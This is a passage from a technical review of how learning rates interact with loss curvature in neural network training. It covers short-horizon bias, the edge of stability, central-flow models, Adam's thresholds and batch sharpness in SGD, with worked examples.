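where a larger exponent b makes the rate decay faster. They tuned η₀ and b for the training loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best b differed by more than a factor of 100 between the shortest and longest horizons. When each schedule ran for 20,000 steps, the one tuned for 100 ended with a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the one tuned for 20,000. Differences in classification error were less drastic, though the 100-step schedule left the network severely undertrained and the 1,000-step schedule gave a noticeably worse test error.

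Tuning during training had the same problem. Wu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the rate and momentum to minimize the loss five steps ahead, on MNIST and on a small CIFAR-10 network. The rates soon became very small, even from widely different starting values, and training became very slow. The tuner had enough computation to minimize the five-step loss well, so the problem was the short-term target itself.

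Using the same mini-batch for all five look-ahead steps removed the noise from the target, but the chosen rates became so large that training was unstable. Ignoring the noise replaces a bias toward rates that are too small with a bias toward rates that are too large.

### When is the greedy rate optimal?

Wu and colleagues conclude that short-horizon bias occurs only when a problem is both noisy and ill-conditioned. They argue that the greedy learning-rate schedule is optimal if the problem is deterministic or if it is spherical, meaning that curvature and noise are the same in every direction.

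The spherical half holds for SGD without momentum. If every curvature is h, the loss depends only on the total mean square error m, and a step changes it to

m_new = (1 − ηh)²m + η² tr(Σ)/B.

If the curvatures are equal and the noise is constant, minimizing m at each step also minimizes it at the end of the run, because for any fixed η, a smaller m now gives a smaller or equal m after the next step, and so on to the end. The noise may differ between directions, because only its trace affects m.

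The claim about the deterministic case is too broad. With exact gradients and no momentum, choosing the learning rate greedily is exact line search, which can be far from optimal on an ill-conditioned problem, as the zigzag example shows. Wu and colleagues rely on a result about choosing the learning rate and momentum together. On a deterministic quadratic, that joint choice reproduces the conjugate gradient method, which reaches the lowest loss any gradient-based method can reach at each step. From x = 1, y = 20, it finds the minimum in two steps, while line search still has 67% of the loss left after the same two steps. Their deterministic experiment included momentum, and there the greedy and optimized schedules matched.

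The best rate for one step can also be bad for a whole run when the gradient noise vanishes at the minimum. In *The High Line*, Collins-Woodfin, Seroussi and colleagues (2024) study SGD with one example per step on linear regression, with many Gaussian features and targets the model can fit exactly. They prove that the greedy rate for the loss is never below λ_min/tr(H²), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H. When half the eigenvalues take one value and half another, the greedy rate settles between one and two times that bound. The best fixed rate is about 1/tr(H).

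If the Hessian H has 500 eigenvalues of 20 and 500 of 1, the greedy rate (the best rate for each single step) becomes 10 to 19 times lower than 1/tr(H), and the run converges slower by about the same factor. Replacing the eigenvalues of 1 with 0.02 increases the gap to 500 to 1,000 times, and the gap has no upper limit.

Being greedy about a different quantity removes the bias in this model. Let x be the error and S = xᵀHx, which is twice the excess loss. With many features, one step changes the expected squared distance to the minimum by about

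−2ηS + η² tr(H)S.

The expected squared distance to the minimum after one step is lowest at η = 1/tr(H), wherever x is. That rate is half the trace condition's limit of 2/tr(H) and is within a constant factor of the best fixed rate. Squared distance weights errors in flat and steep directions equally, but an error in a flat direction adds little to the loss.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) uses "greedy" differently, for a fixed rate of 1/β, where β is the smoothness constant of the single-example losses. On quadratics where one solution fits every example, that rate is often the most effective in practice. Because it is fixed, it can't shrink in response to the steep directions as the one-step rule does.

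### Tuning over longer horizons

The direct remedy is to judge a schedule by the result at the end of the run. Micaelli and Storkey (2020), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*, computed the derivatives of an image network's final validation loss with respect to its learning rates, through about 10,000 training steps. These derivatives are very noisy, because a small early change can lead to completely different final parameters. Their method makes neighbouring steps share one learning rate, which averages out much of the noise.

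On CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, one momentum value and one weight-decay value (how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero), the method matched the best settings from a compute-heavy grid search within three hours. The next-fastest method needed 60 hours. A greedy method ended with test accuracy about 10 percentage points lower. The long horizon was not enough by itself, because on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, tuning each step's rate separately over the whole run produced rates that were much too high.

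The benefit of a longer horizon also depends on the task. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) found that tuning over full runs gave substantially better results than short-horizon tuning on small regression datasets, but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST. The paper's tentative explanation is that the simple regression tasks resemble the quadratic model more closely.

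*Simple and Effective Gradient-Based Tuning of Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022) found no short-horizon bias when tuning momentum greedily, so momentum may not be subject to it. When the learning rate was tuned alongside momentum, the learning rate rose at the start of training, which the noisy quadratic model doesn't fully explain.

*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) studied warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. It used three short runs to predict the best choice for a 128,000-step run. Extending the short runs from 20,000 to 64,000 steps did not steadily improve the prediction, and most of the change came at the short end of that range.

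### Lowering the rate late in the run

A schedule that keeps the rate high and then drops it doesn't require differentiating through the whole run. Many language-model developers use one called warmup-stable-decay, which raises the rate, holds it constant for most of training and lowers it rapidly at the end. During the constant phase, the loss is higher than under a gradually falling schedule, but it drops sharply during the decay and often ends lower.

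Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this with a loss shaped like a river valley, with steep hillsides and a gently sloping river at the bottom. They prove that after k steps at rate η, the expected loss is about the loss at a distance along the river proportional to ηk, plus an extra amount proportional to η. A high rate moves the parameters further along the river, but noise also bounces them up the hillsides. Lowering the rate later removes the extra amount, so the loss falls to reflect the progress along the river. The proof for SGD assumes that the river is straight and that noise acts only across it.

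They looked for the valley in a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters. They took checkpoints after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens and measured the loss along the straight line between them. With a constant learning rate, the loss dipped between the checkpoints, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. When the rate decayed over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second. Both patterns fit the valley account, although measurements along one line can't show the shape of the loss in other directions.

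Wen and colleagues propose that the steep directions come from unpredictable text. In a toy language where each city has its own mix of residents' names, they prove that the total curvature for a city at the minimum is 1 minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. This curvature is near 0 for a city where nearly everyone is called Ken and near 1 for a city with many equally common names. On this account, the model learns nearly certain facts while the learning rate is high and fine-tunes the probabilities of uncertain words as the rate decays.

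The theory also implies that the decay phase makes progress along the river, so discarding it wastes work. Wen and colleagues therefore tested raising the rate again and continuing training from the decayed checkpoint. On models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, one such run performed about as well at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens as separate runs with a cosine schedule tuned for each length. The results were not very sensitive to how long the decay lasted, as long as it was roughly 10% of training and did not start just after a loss spike.

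## Does the curvature limit stay fixed while a network trains?

The stability thresholds in the last two sections assume a fixed Hessian. In full-batch training of a network, λ_max instead tends to climb to about 2/η and stay there, as it did in the 25-parameter network described at the start. The learning rate therefore also determines how much curvature the run ends up with.

### The sharpness rises to 2/η

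Cohen and colleagues established this pattern in 2021 by training networks with exact gradients at several constant learning rates and measuring λ_max along the way. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At the very small rate of 2/600, its λ_max dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of the run without reaching 600. They named this rise progressive sharpening. At larger rates, λ_max reached 2/η partway through training and then hovered at or just above it, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer stretches. They named this regime the edge of stability.

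Before λ_max reaches 2/η, runs at different learning rates often follow almost the same path. In the small network, 100 steps at 0.01 and 50 steps at 0.02 led to the same sharpness, because η times the number of steps is the same for both. The shared path is the gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Each run leaves it shortly after its sharpness passes its own 2/η. A transformer and a deep linear network did not track the gradient flow closely, but their sharpness still rose to 2/η.

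The pattern held for eleven fully connected and convolutional networks on the same 5,000 images, with both squared-error and cross-entropy losses, and for three standard image networks on the whole of CIFAR-10. With momentum, λ_max settled at the threshold that the quadratic theory gives, which is higher than 2/η for Polyak momentum and lower for Nesterov momentum. The next few eigenvalues also rose until they levelled off near 2/η.

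Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so λ_max may stay below 2/η. With cross-entropy, λ_max usually drops at the end of training, because the loss has less curvature once the model assigns high probability to the correct answers. Neither this study nor the later work on central flows explains why progressive sharpening occurs.

### A measured limit returns the rate in use

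At the edge of stability, 2/λ_max is roughly equal to the learning rate η. A network trained at η = 0.01 has a sharpness (λ_max) of about 200, so the measured limit is about 0.01. If the same network trains at η = 0.02, its sharpness settles at about 100 and the measured limit is about 0.02. We therefore can't tell from either measurement whether the other rate would have worked.

The limit also follows the learning rate when the rate changes during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the rate to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise and continued until it reached the new threshold, so 2/λ_max fell from about 0.01 to about 0.0067.

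Keeping the learning rate below 2/λ_max for a whole run can take a lot of computation. The VGG network described earlier would need at least 16,622 steps to reach 99% training accuracy at a constant rate low enough to stay stable throughout. It took 329 steps at a rate of 0.16, which is half the limit at initialization but about 180 times the limit at the point of highest curvature on the gradient-flow path.

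Cohen and colleagues found that recomputing the classical learning rate η = 1/λ_max during training worked clearly worse than keeping it at its initial value, even though the constant rate often raised the loss and the recomputed rate did not. The recomputed rate always stays in the stable range, so it never triggers the oscillations that hold the curvature down. As the network sharpens, the recomputed rate keeps shrinking.

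### How oscillation lowers the curvature

A run with λ_max above 2/η diverges on a fixed quadratic, but in a network the resulting oscillation can push the parameters towards lower curvature. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) derives this feedback from a third-order expansion of the loss.

At the reference point, λ_max is exactly 2/η. Let x be the displacement of the weights from that point along the top eigenvector u, and let y be the amount by which λ_max at the current weights exceeds 2/η. The feedback has four stages.

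1. **Sharpening.** While x is small, descending the loss raises λ_max. Each step adds ηα to y, where α = −∇L·∇λ_max measures how strongly the downhill direction points towards higher sharpness.
2. **Growth.** A step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y), which equals −(1 + ηy). Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows exponentially.
3. **Curvature reduction.** As x grows, the quadratic model stops being accurate. The gradient at the displaced point contains an extra term, ½x²∇λ_max. A gradient step moves against it, which lowers y by ½ηβx², where β = ‖∇λ_max‖².
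4. **Recovery.** Once y is negative, x shrinks again. Sharpening then takes over and the cycle restarts.

The extra term in the third stage comes from the cubic part of the loss. The curvature along u is uᵀHu, so its gradient is a third derivative of the loss, and displacement along u brings that derivative into the gradient with a factor of x². Because x² is the same on both sides of the valley, the sideways pushes cancel from one step to the next but the pushes towards lower curvature add up. Together, the four stages give

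x_new = −(1 + ηy)x and y_new = y + η(α − βx²/2).

The curvature starts to fall when |x| exceeds √(2α/β).

A loss with two parameters, x and s, follows these equations exactly:

L = ½sx² + 2(30 − s).

Here s is the curvature along x, and the second term rewards larger s, so α = 2 and β = 1. At η = 0.1 the threshold is s = 20. A gradient step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1s and adds 0.2 − 0.05x² to s. Starting from x = 0.5 and s = 20:

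| Steps taken | Curvature s | Size of x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.50 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 1.10 | 29.6 |
| 14 | 22.2 | 2.25 | 72.0 |
| 20 | 19.1 | 5.10 | 270.1 |
| 24 | 16.5 | 1.74 | 52.0 |
| 30 | 17.4 | 0.17 | 25.4 |
| 43 | 20.0 | 0.02 | 20.0 |

The curvature s rises until |x| passes √(2α/β) = 2, at step 14. It then falls below 20, and |x| shrinks. If s had stayed at its step-10 value of 21.8, as on a fixed quadratic, |x| would have grown by 18% a step and reached about 250 by step 43.

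A smaller x at the start of a cycle leads to a larger overshoot, because the curvature has longer to rise before the oscillation is big enough to stop it. In this example the second cycle starts with x = 0.02 instead of 0.5, so it overshoots more than the first. But in the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles died down after a few rounds, and |x| settled near √(2α/β).

They prove that, under conditions on the loss, gradient descent stays close to a constrained path. Each step on that path is an ordinary gradient step followed by a move to the nearest point where λ_max is at most 2/η and the slope along u is zero. The loss on the constrained path falls at every step. The actual loss is higher by a bounded amount, about x²/η, so over a long run the steady decrease outweighs the oscillation. Progress can also be fast because the constraint blocks movement in only two directions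 and the large learning rate applies in all the others.

Damian and colleagues checked the predictions on a fully connected and a convolutional network, both trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a two-layer transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences. The equations accurately predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path. But the theorem covers only a limited number of steps, and it assumes progressive sharpening and a single unstable eigenvalue. Their runs became much more chaotic when several eigenvalues were unstable. In some runs, especially with logistic loss, the fourth derivative was too large for the basic equations, so the researchers had to use a more general version.

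Self-stabilization may also explain why training can stay stable at a high learning rate if the rate is raised gradually. If η rises slightly above 2/λ_max, the oscillation stays moderate and brings the sharpness down to the new 2/η. After a large jump, the parameters may diverge before the curvature has time to fall. Damian and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation of learning-rate warm-up, not as a tested result. If it is right, a measured 2/λ_max is more useful for judging the risk of a sudden jump than for predicting the highest rate a run can reach gradually.

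### Averaging out the oscillation

The exact path at the edge of stability is hard to analyse, particularly when several directions oscillate together. In their paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues model its local average instead. Averaged over the oscillation, x is zero but x² is not, so the average gradient is

∇L + ½σ²∇λ_max,

where σ² is the mean square of x. Experiments show that λ_max stays near 2/η, and only one value of σ² is consistent with that: the one at which the oscillation cancels progressive sharpening. This value is σ² = 2α/β. In the two-parameter example it is 4, which corresponds to an oscillation of size 2.

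This smooth path is the central flow. While λ_max is below 2/η, the central flow is the ordinary gradient flow. When λ_max reaches 2/η, the central flow removes the part of the gradient that would raise λ_max further and follows the rest. The same idea works for several eigenvalues at once, with a covariance matrix for the oscillations in place of σ².

The main test trained a small vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01. The largest eigenvalue reached the threshold of 2/η = 200 at about step 2,900, and the second reached it at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual parameters throughout, while the gradient flow moved steadily away from them. Once three eigenvalues were at the threshold, the central flow also predicted the average size of the oscillation in each of their directions, although the individual swings looked erratic.

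The average training loss is approximately the loss on the central flow plus the total variance of the oscillations divided by η. The first term never increases, so the training loss can rise simply because the oscillations have grown, even while the loss on the central flow keeps falling.

In this model, the learning rate sets the speed along the path and confines the path to the region where λ_max is at most 2/η. A higher rate allows faster movement within a smaller region. In full-batch training, Cohen and colleagues found that the gain in speed usually matters more, as long as the run doesn't diverge.

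The derivation takes the threshold 2/η from experiments, so the central flow cannot predict whether a particular run will diverge. Its accuracy also declines as the learning rate grows. On some problems, higher-order terms make its predicted oscillations slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate over a long run. Large loss spikes can also make it inaccurate. Both the accumulated errors and the spikes were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

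### Competing descriptions of the same path

Several 2026 papers derive the central flow more carefully or replace it. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) looks for a setting in which the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. Berthier writes the loss as g + εh, where g forms a steep valley and the small term εh pulls the parameters along the valley floor. Letting η shrink to zero alone doesn't work, because the threshold 2/η becomes infinite and the curvature never reaches it.

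As ε shrinks, three timescales grow further apart. The sign of x flips at every step, a self-stabilization cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, those are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps, up to constant factors. The central flow describes only the movement along the valley, and the cycles appear as a correction proportional to √ε.

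Berthier's calculation is a formal expansion, not a proof that gradient descent converges to the central flow. It assumes that the limiting path never exceeds the stability threshold, and Berthier notes that the prediction fails on some artificial losses that violate this assumption. His basic example resembles the two-parameter loss above, but has an added x³ term that damps the cycles, as also happens in networks.

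Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, average over less. They treat two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod and write equations for its midpoint and its length. Their simplest example of stabilization is the one-parameter loss

L = ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴,

whose curvature at w = 0 is S. If S is above 2/η, gradient descent can't settle at zero, but it can alternate between two points at a distance of √((S − 2/η)/Q) from it. With η = 0.1, S = 22 and Q = 1, the two points are ±1.41. The run neither diverges nor moves to a flatter place. It keeps bouncing at an amplitude where the loss is flat enough for each step to land exactly on the opposite side.

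Regis and Chewi found that Rod Flow was about as accurate as the central flow on representative networks. They designed it for the later, steady part of the edge of stability, not for the turbulent period when λ_max first crosses 2/η. Marion (2026) focuses on that period in *Edge Flow*, and criticizes Rod Flow for missing self-stabilization there and the central flow for being hard to simulate and analyse.

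Edge Flow has separate equations for the oscillation's centre, direction and size. The size grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to λ_max − 2/η. The 2/η threshold therefore emerges from the feedback between size and curvature, whereas it is built into the central flow as a constraint. On a vision transformer trained at η = 0.02, Edge Flow reproduced the first overshoot in sharpness and the accompanying loss spikes. The spikes did not match exactly, which Marion attributes to errors from simulating the equations in discrete steps.

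At its coarsest setting, simulating Edge Flow takes two gradients and one Hessian-vector product per training step. Marion estimates that this is about three times the computation of gradient descent, counting the Hessian-vector product as one gradient. With the timings reported earlier for those products, it would be four to seven times. Marion also found that maintaining a larger minimum oscillation starts self-stabilization sooner and reduces the early spikes. In the two-parameter example, a cycle that starts with a larger x likewise has a smaller overshoot.

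Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, later showed that Rod Flow and the central flow come from a single function of two points w and w′:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

Setting the function's derivative with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), a gradient step from w to w′. Setting its derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives a gradient step from w′ back to w. The function is therefore stationary exactly where gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two. Rod Flow averages only over the flips from step to step, whereas the central flow also averages over the self-stabilization cycles, so much of their disagreement about the first overshoot comes from a difference in what they are meant to describe. Some of it came from an error in the original Rod Flow, which the new derivation corrects, and the corrected version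 follows gradient descent through the transition. The paper also derives both flows for Adam and AdamW and finds that they track a small network more accurately than a flow without oscillations.

### Adam adjusts its steps as well

For Adam, the relevant curvature is the one measured after its rescaling. If P is the diagonal matrix of the running averages that Adam divides by, the preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that in full-batch training it rises and settles near

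(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η),

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At the usual β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η. The formula is the Polyak threshold, 3.8/η, multiplied by ten, because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁ = 0.1 before adding it to the running sum.

The theory behind the formula strictly applies only when P is fixed, so Cohen and colleagues first tested "frozen Adam". They stopped an Adam run partway, saved its averages, and trained a new network from scratch with those averages held constant. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there. Ordinary Adam settled at the same value on fully connected and convolutional networks, even when its averages adapted quickly. Eight other adaptive methods or variants settled near their own thresholds. At extremely small learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off below the threshold.

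Under frozen Adam, the ordinary sharpness λ_max mostly stopped rising once the run reached its threshold. Under real Adam it usually kept rising, because Adam can respond to higher curvature by enlarging P, which shortens its steps, while gradient descent at a fixed rate can only move to flatter regions. Measuring λ_max without Adam's rescaling therefore gives little information about which learning rates Adam can use.

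This adjustment is easier to see in a simpler method, Scalar RMSProp. It uses one step size for all parameters, η divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient length. When the step is too large, the parameters oscillate and the gradients grow, which shortens the step. The central-flow analysis by Cohen and colleagues shows that at the edge of stability the actual step size settles, on average, at 2/λ_max, the largest stable step, even though the optimizer never computes a Hessian.

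At the edge of stability, η affects this method only by changing how strongly the oscillations push towards lower curvature. A larger η often slows progress at first, but later leads to flatter regions where 2/λ_max is higher and the steps are longer. Cohen and colleagues tested whether this matters by simulating a version that also set its step size to 2/λ_max but had no push towards lower curvature. Over a long run it was slower, because it passed through sharper regions where 2/λ_max was smaller.

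### Curvature in OLMo-2

To track curvature in larger models, Kalra and colleagues used critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the one-step limit along the optimizer's update. They first checked it on a language model with about 100 million parameters, trained with AdamW under a warmup-stable-decay schedule. For this model they could also compute the preconditioned sharpness, which fell during warm-up, stayed near its threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but fluctuated below the threshold, since it averages curvature over many directions.

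AdamW's weight decay slightly lowers the threshold. For a decay strength γ, Kalra and colleagues derive a threshold of (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). With β₁ = 0.9, η = 0.0003 and γ = 0.1, decay lowers it by 1.9, from about 126,667.

They then measured critical sharpness at saved checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Its developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called mid-training, on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mixture. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and fell for most of the rest of training. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then increased throughout both stages. This agrees with the small experiments, where a falling learning rate raises the threshold and the curvature rises with it.

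The measurements don't show whether OLMo-2 trained at the edge of stability. Kalra and colleagues used batches of about 65,000 tokens, roughly a sixtieth of the original size, and a smaller batch changes the threshold. They also lacked the optimizer's saved averages, so at each checkpoint they rebuilt the averages over 100 steps without updating the parameters, then averaged the measurements from the next 100 steps. The absolute values may therefore differ from those in the original run.

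A rise in critical sharpness also does not prove that λ_max rose by the same amount, because critical sharpness increases if updates turn towards steep directions while the Hessian stays the same. Noisier gradients late in training could have that effect. The measurements in the two stages used different text, so the trend within each stage is better evidence than a comparison between them. The checkpoints do show that, over most of OLMo-2's training, the largest step along its updates that would not raise the loss became smaller.

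## What limits the learning rate when training uses mini-batches?

With exact gradients, λ_max climbs to about 2/η and stays there. With mini-batches it usually stops lower, and it stops lower still as the batch gets smaller. For example, in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. λ_max settled at about 202 with full batches and about 131 with batches of 50.

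Some measure of curvature other than λ_max must limit the learning rate in the run with batches of 50. If λ_max set the limit, that run could use a learning rate of up to 2/131, or about 0.015. But in similar runs, Andreyev and Beneventano found that raising the learning rate can make the loss spike even when λ_max is below the new 2/η.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) saw part of this pattern before anyone named the edge of stability. In *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, they trained several image networks on CIFAR-10 and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on English text. λ_max rose early in training, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. In every setting they examined, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch gave a lower and earlier peak.

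Movement along the steepest direction seems to hold the curvature down. Jastrzębski and colleagues continued one training run twice, changing the updates each time. When they removed the part along the top eigenvector, the network reached a sharper region at about the same loss. When they kept only that part, λ_max fell but the loss rose.

### Two ratios that can both equal 2/η

For a random mini-batch, let g_B be its gradient and H_B the Hessian of its loss. The batch sharpness is

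E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E‖g_B‖².

Batch sharpness limits the learning rate η. It is the average curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's own gradient, weighted by the gradient's squared length. In the quadratic model, a step of −ηg_B changes the loss on the same mini-batch by −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_Bg_B. This change averages to zero when η is 2 divided by the batch sharpness. Below that rate, a step lowers the loss on its own mini-batch on average.

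The gradient-noise interaction looks similar:

E[g_Bᵀ H g_B] / ‖g‖².

It uses the Hessian and gradient of the full training loss, and 2 divided by this ratio is the one-step ceiling.

Cohen and colleagues argued in 2021 that any general account of SGD must reduce to the edge of stability when the batch is the whole dataset. Both ratios meet that requirement, because with the full batch they equal the directional curvature, which also settles near 2/η.

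Two models, each with one parameter and two examples, show how the ratios differ. In the model with separate minima, the examples have losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)². Both have curvature 1, and a single-example step replaces x by (1 − η)x ± η. The model with a shared minimum is the earlier one, with curvatures 1 and 9. The table gives values for single-example batches. For separate minima, these are averages over the noise floor at η = 0.1.

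| Quantity | Separate minima | Shared minimum |
|---|---|---|
| λ_max | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient-noise interaction | 20 | 8.2 |
| Batch sharpness | 1 | 8.9 |
| 2 divided by the true stability threshold | 1 | 8.2 |

With separate minima, SGD is stable at any η below 2. The gradient-noise interaction is still 20, or 2/η, because SGD has settled at its noise floor, where this interaction equals 2/η at any curvature. Batch sharpness stays at 1, far below 2/η, as it should for a stable run.

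With a shared minimum, λ_max is too low, the gradient-noise interaction matches the true threshold, and batch sharpness is slightly too high.

Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish two kinds of oscillation. Noise-driven oscillation, as in the model with separate minima, only gets wider when η rises. In curvature-driven oscillation, the steps overshoot so far that a higher η pushes the parameters out of their region of the loss surface and the loss spikes, an event they call a catapult. A gradient-noise interaction near 2/η can accompany either kind, so it cannot be used to tell whether a higher learning rate would cause a catapult.

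### Changing the settings in the middle of a run

To find out which ratio matters in networks, Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used plain SGD, squared-error loss and constant learning rates. Batch sharpness rose and then hovered near 2/η at every batch size they tried, while the loss kept falling. λ_max stopped rising when batch sharpness did. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability and also found it on SVHN and on 32,000 CIFAR-10 images.

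The gradient-noise interaction reached 2/η before batch sharpness, which was still climbing, so the researchers could separate the two by doubling η partway through training, which halves 2/η. The loss spiked if batch sharpness was already above the new 2/η. It did not spike if batch sharpness was still below, even though the gradient-noise interaction had already levelled off. Shrinking the batch also caused spikes only when batch sharpness exceeded the threshold. These spikes could not have been predicted from λ_max, which was below both the old and the new 2/η in the runs at the edge.

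After a spike, batch sharpness settled at the new 2/η and λ_max ended lower than before. Lowering η or enlarging the batch instead restarted progressive sharpening. When the researchers lowered η, batch sharpness dropped before it began to rise, which they could not explain. λ_max also rose, but it stopped below the level it reaches when the whole run uses the lower rate, so the final λ_max depends on the run's history as well as its current settings.

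Some runs spike even with fixed settings. Batch sharpness is an average over mini-batches, but SGD uses one mini-batch at a time, so it occasionally draws several unusually sharp ones in a row and overshoots. Batch sharpness then shoots up, drops, and gradually climbs back to 2/η.

*Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026) turns the experiment into a general test. The test restarts training from a checkpoint with a slightly higher η or a slightly smaller batch, and compares the result with an unchanged continuation. A spike in only the altered run is evidence that training was near a stability limit. Because the test needs no measure of curvature, it can also show whether a proposed measure is the right one.

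### How well theory supports batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano also prove a theorem about quadratic losses when η is at most 2/λ_max. Their Theorem 1 states that, for some absolute constant c, the average squared length of the mini-batch gradients grows exponentially if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η + cη. SGD then leaves any region in which the quadratic model holds.

The model with a shared minimum shows that this statement needs a correction. At η = 0.23, 2/η is 8.70, which is below the batch sharpness of 8.90. Yet one step multiplies the mean square of x by

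½[(1 − 0.23)² + (1 − 2.07)²] = 0.87,

so the gradients shrink. A c of 0.9 or more would exclude this case. But multiplying the loss by 100 and dividing η by 100 leaves the run unchanged, and c would then have to be 10,000 times larger. The margin must depend on the scale of the curvature, so no single constant can work.

The discrepancy is small unless batches are tiny. For one Gaussian feature with average curvature λ and batch size B, the batch sharpness is (B + 4)λ/B and the true stability threshold for the learning rate is 2B/((B + 2)λ). Dividing 2 by the batch sharpness gives a learning rate 40% below the true threshold at B = 1 and 6% below it at B = 32. In these one-parameter models, where all examples share a minimum, a learning rate below 2 divided by the batch sharpness is always stable.

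Beneventano and the later paper on momentum define batch sharpness differently, as the average of g_BᵀH_Bg_B/‖g_B‖² over mini-batches. This definition gives 5 instead of 8.9 for the model with a shared minimum, and the corresponding learning rate of 0.4 is well above the true threshold of 0.244. The two definitions agree when all mini-batch gradients have about the same length, but otherwise values from different papers may not be directly comparable.

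The experiments do not rely on the theorem, but they cover only image classification, mostly with fixed learning rates and standard architectures. Andreyev and Beneventano did not study momentum or Adam in that work, and they say that a full theoretical account is still missing.

### Why noisy gradient descent differs from SGD

Many theories treat SGD as gradient descent plus random noise in the gradient. A mini-batch also changes the Hessian, however, and Andreyev and Beneventano tested whether this matters. They compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with three noisy versions of gradient descent:

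- Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction;
- Gaussian noise with SGD's variance for each parameter, but no correlations between parameters;
- random Gaussian weights on the training examples, which vary the gradient and the Hessian together.

Only the version with random weights kept λ_max well below 2/η, as SGD did.

If every example has the same Hessian H, then g_BᵀHg_B is at most λ_max‖g_B‖² for every mini-batch, so batch sharpness cannot exceed λ_max. The stability threshold is then 2/λ_max, as it is for additive noise. Continuous-time models of SGD usually keep only the average Hessian, so they leave out the variation in the Hessian across examples that lowers the threshold.

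### The sharpness gap

Liao and colleagues explain the lower plateau of λ_max through gradient noise alone. They add noise to the self-stabilisation equations for full-batch training. As before, x is the displacement along the top eigenvector u, and y is the amount by which λ_max exceeds 2/η. One step now gives

x_new = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ and y_new = y + η(α − βx²/2).

Here ζ is the gradient noise along u, with mean zero and variance σ_u² = uᵀΣu/B. As before, α = −∇L·∇λ_max is the strength of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of ∇λ_max, but β now excludes the component along u.

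At equilibrium, the averages of y and x² stop changing. The average of y is constant only if

E[x²] = 2α/β.

This condition is the same with and without noise. If x and y are nearly uncorrelated, the average of x² is constant only if

E[x²] = (1 + ηȳ)²E[x²] + η²σ_u²,

where ȳ is the average of y. The noise term is positive, so (1 + ηȳ)² must be less than 1, and ȳ must be negative. When ηȳ is small, (1 + ηȳ)² is about 1 + 2ηȳ. Solving for ȳ and substituting 2α/β for E[x²] gives

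ȳ = −ηβσ_u²/(4α), so λ_max ≈ 2/η − ηβσ_u²/(4α).

The sharpness gap is the amount subtracted from 2/η. The oscillation along u must reach a certain size to cancel progressive sharpening. Without noise, only instability can sustain that oscillation, so λ_max stays at 2/η. With noise supplying part of the oscillation, the two effects balance at a lower λ_max.

The earlier two-parameter example had α = 2, β = 1, η = 0.1 and a threshold of 20. If the noise variance σ_u² is 40, the gap below the threshold is 0.5 and λ_max settles at about 19.5. Cutting the batch size to a quarter raises σ_u² to 160, so the gap grows to 2 and λ_max settles at about 18.

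Liao and colleagues measured how far below its full-batch level λ_max settles at different batch sizes, using a fully connected network with tanh activations, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and η = 0.01. λ_max settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The gap shrank as B^(−1.27), compared with the predicted B^(−1). The measured noise variance shrank as B^(−1.21), so the gap followed the noise closely. Drawing batches without replacement explains a little of the departure from the prediction, since it gives an exponent of about −1.07 over this range.

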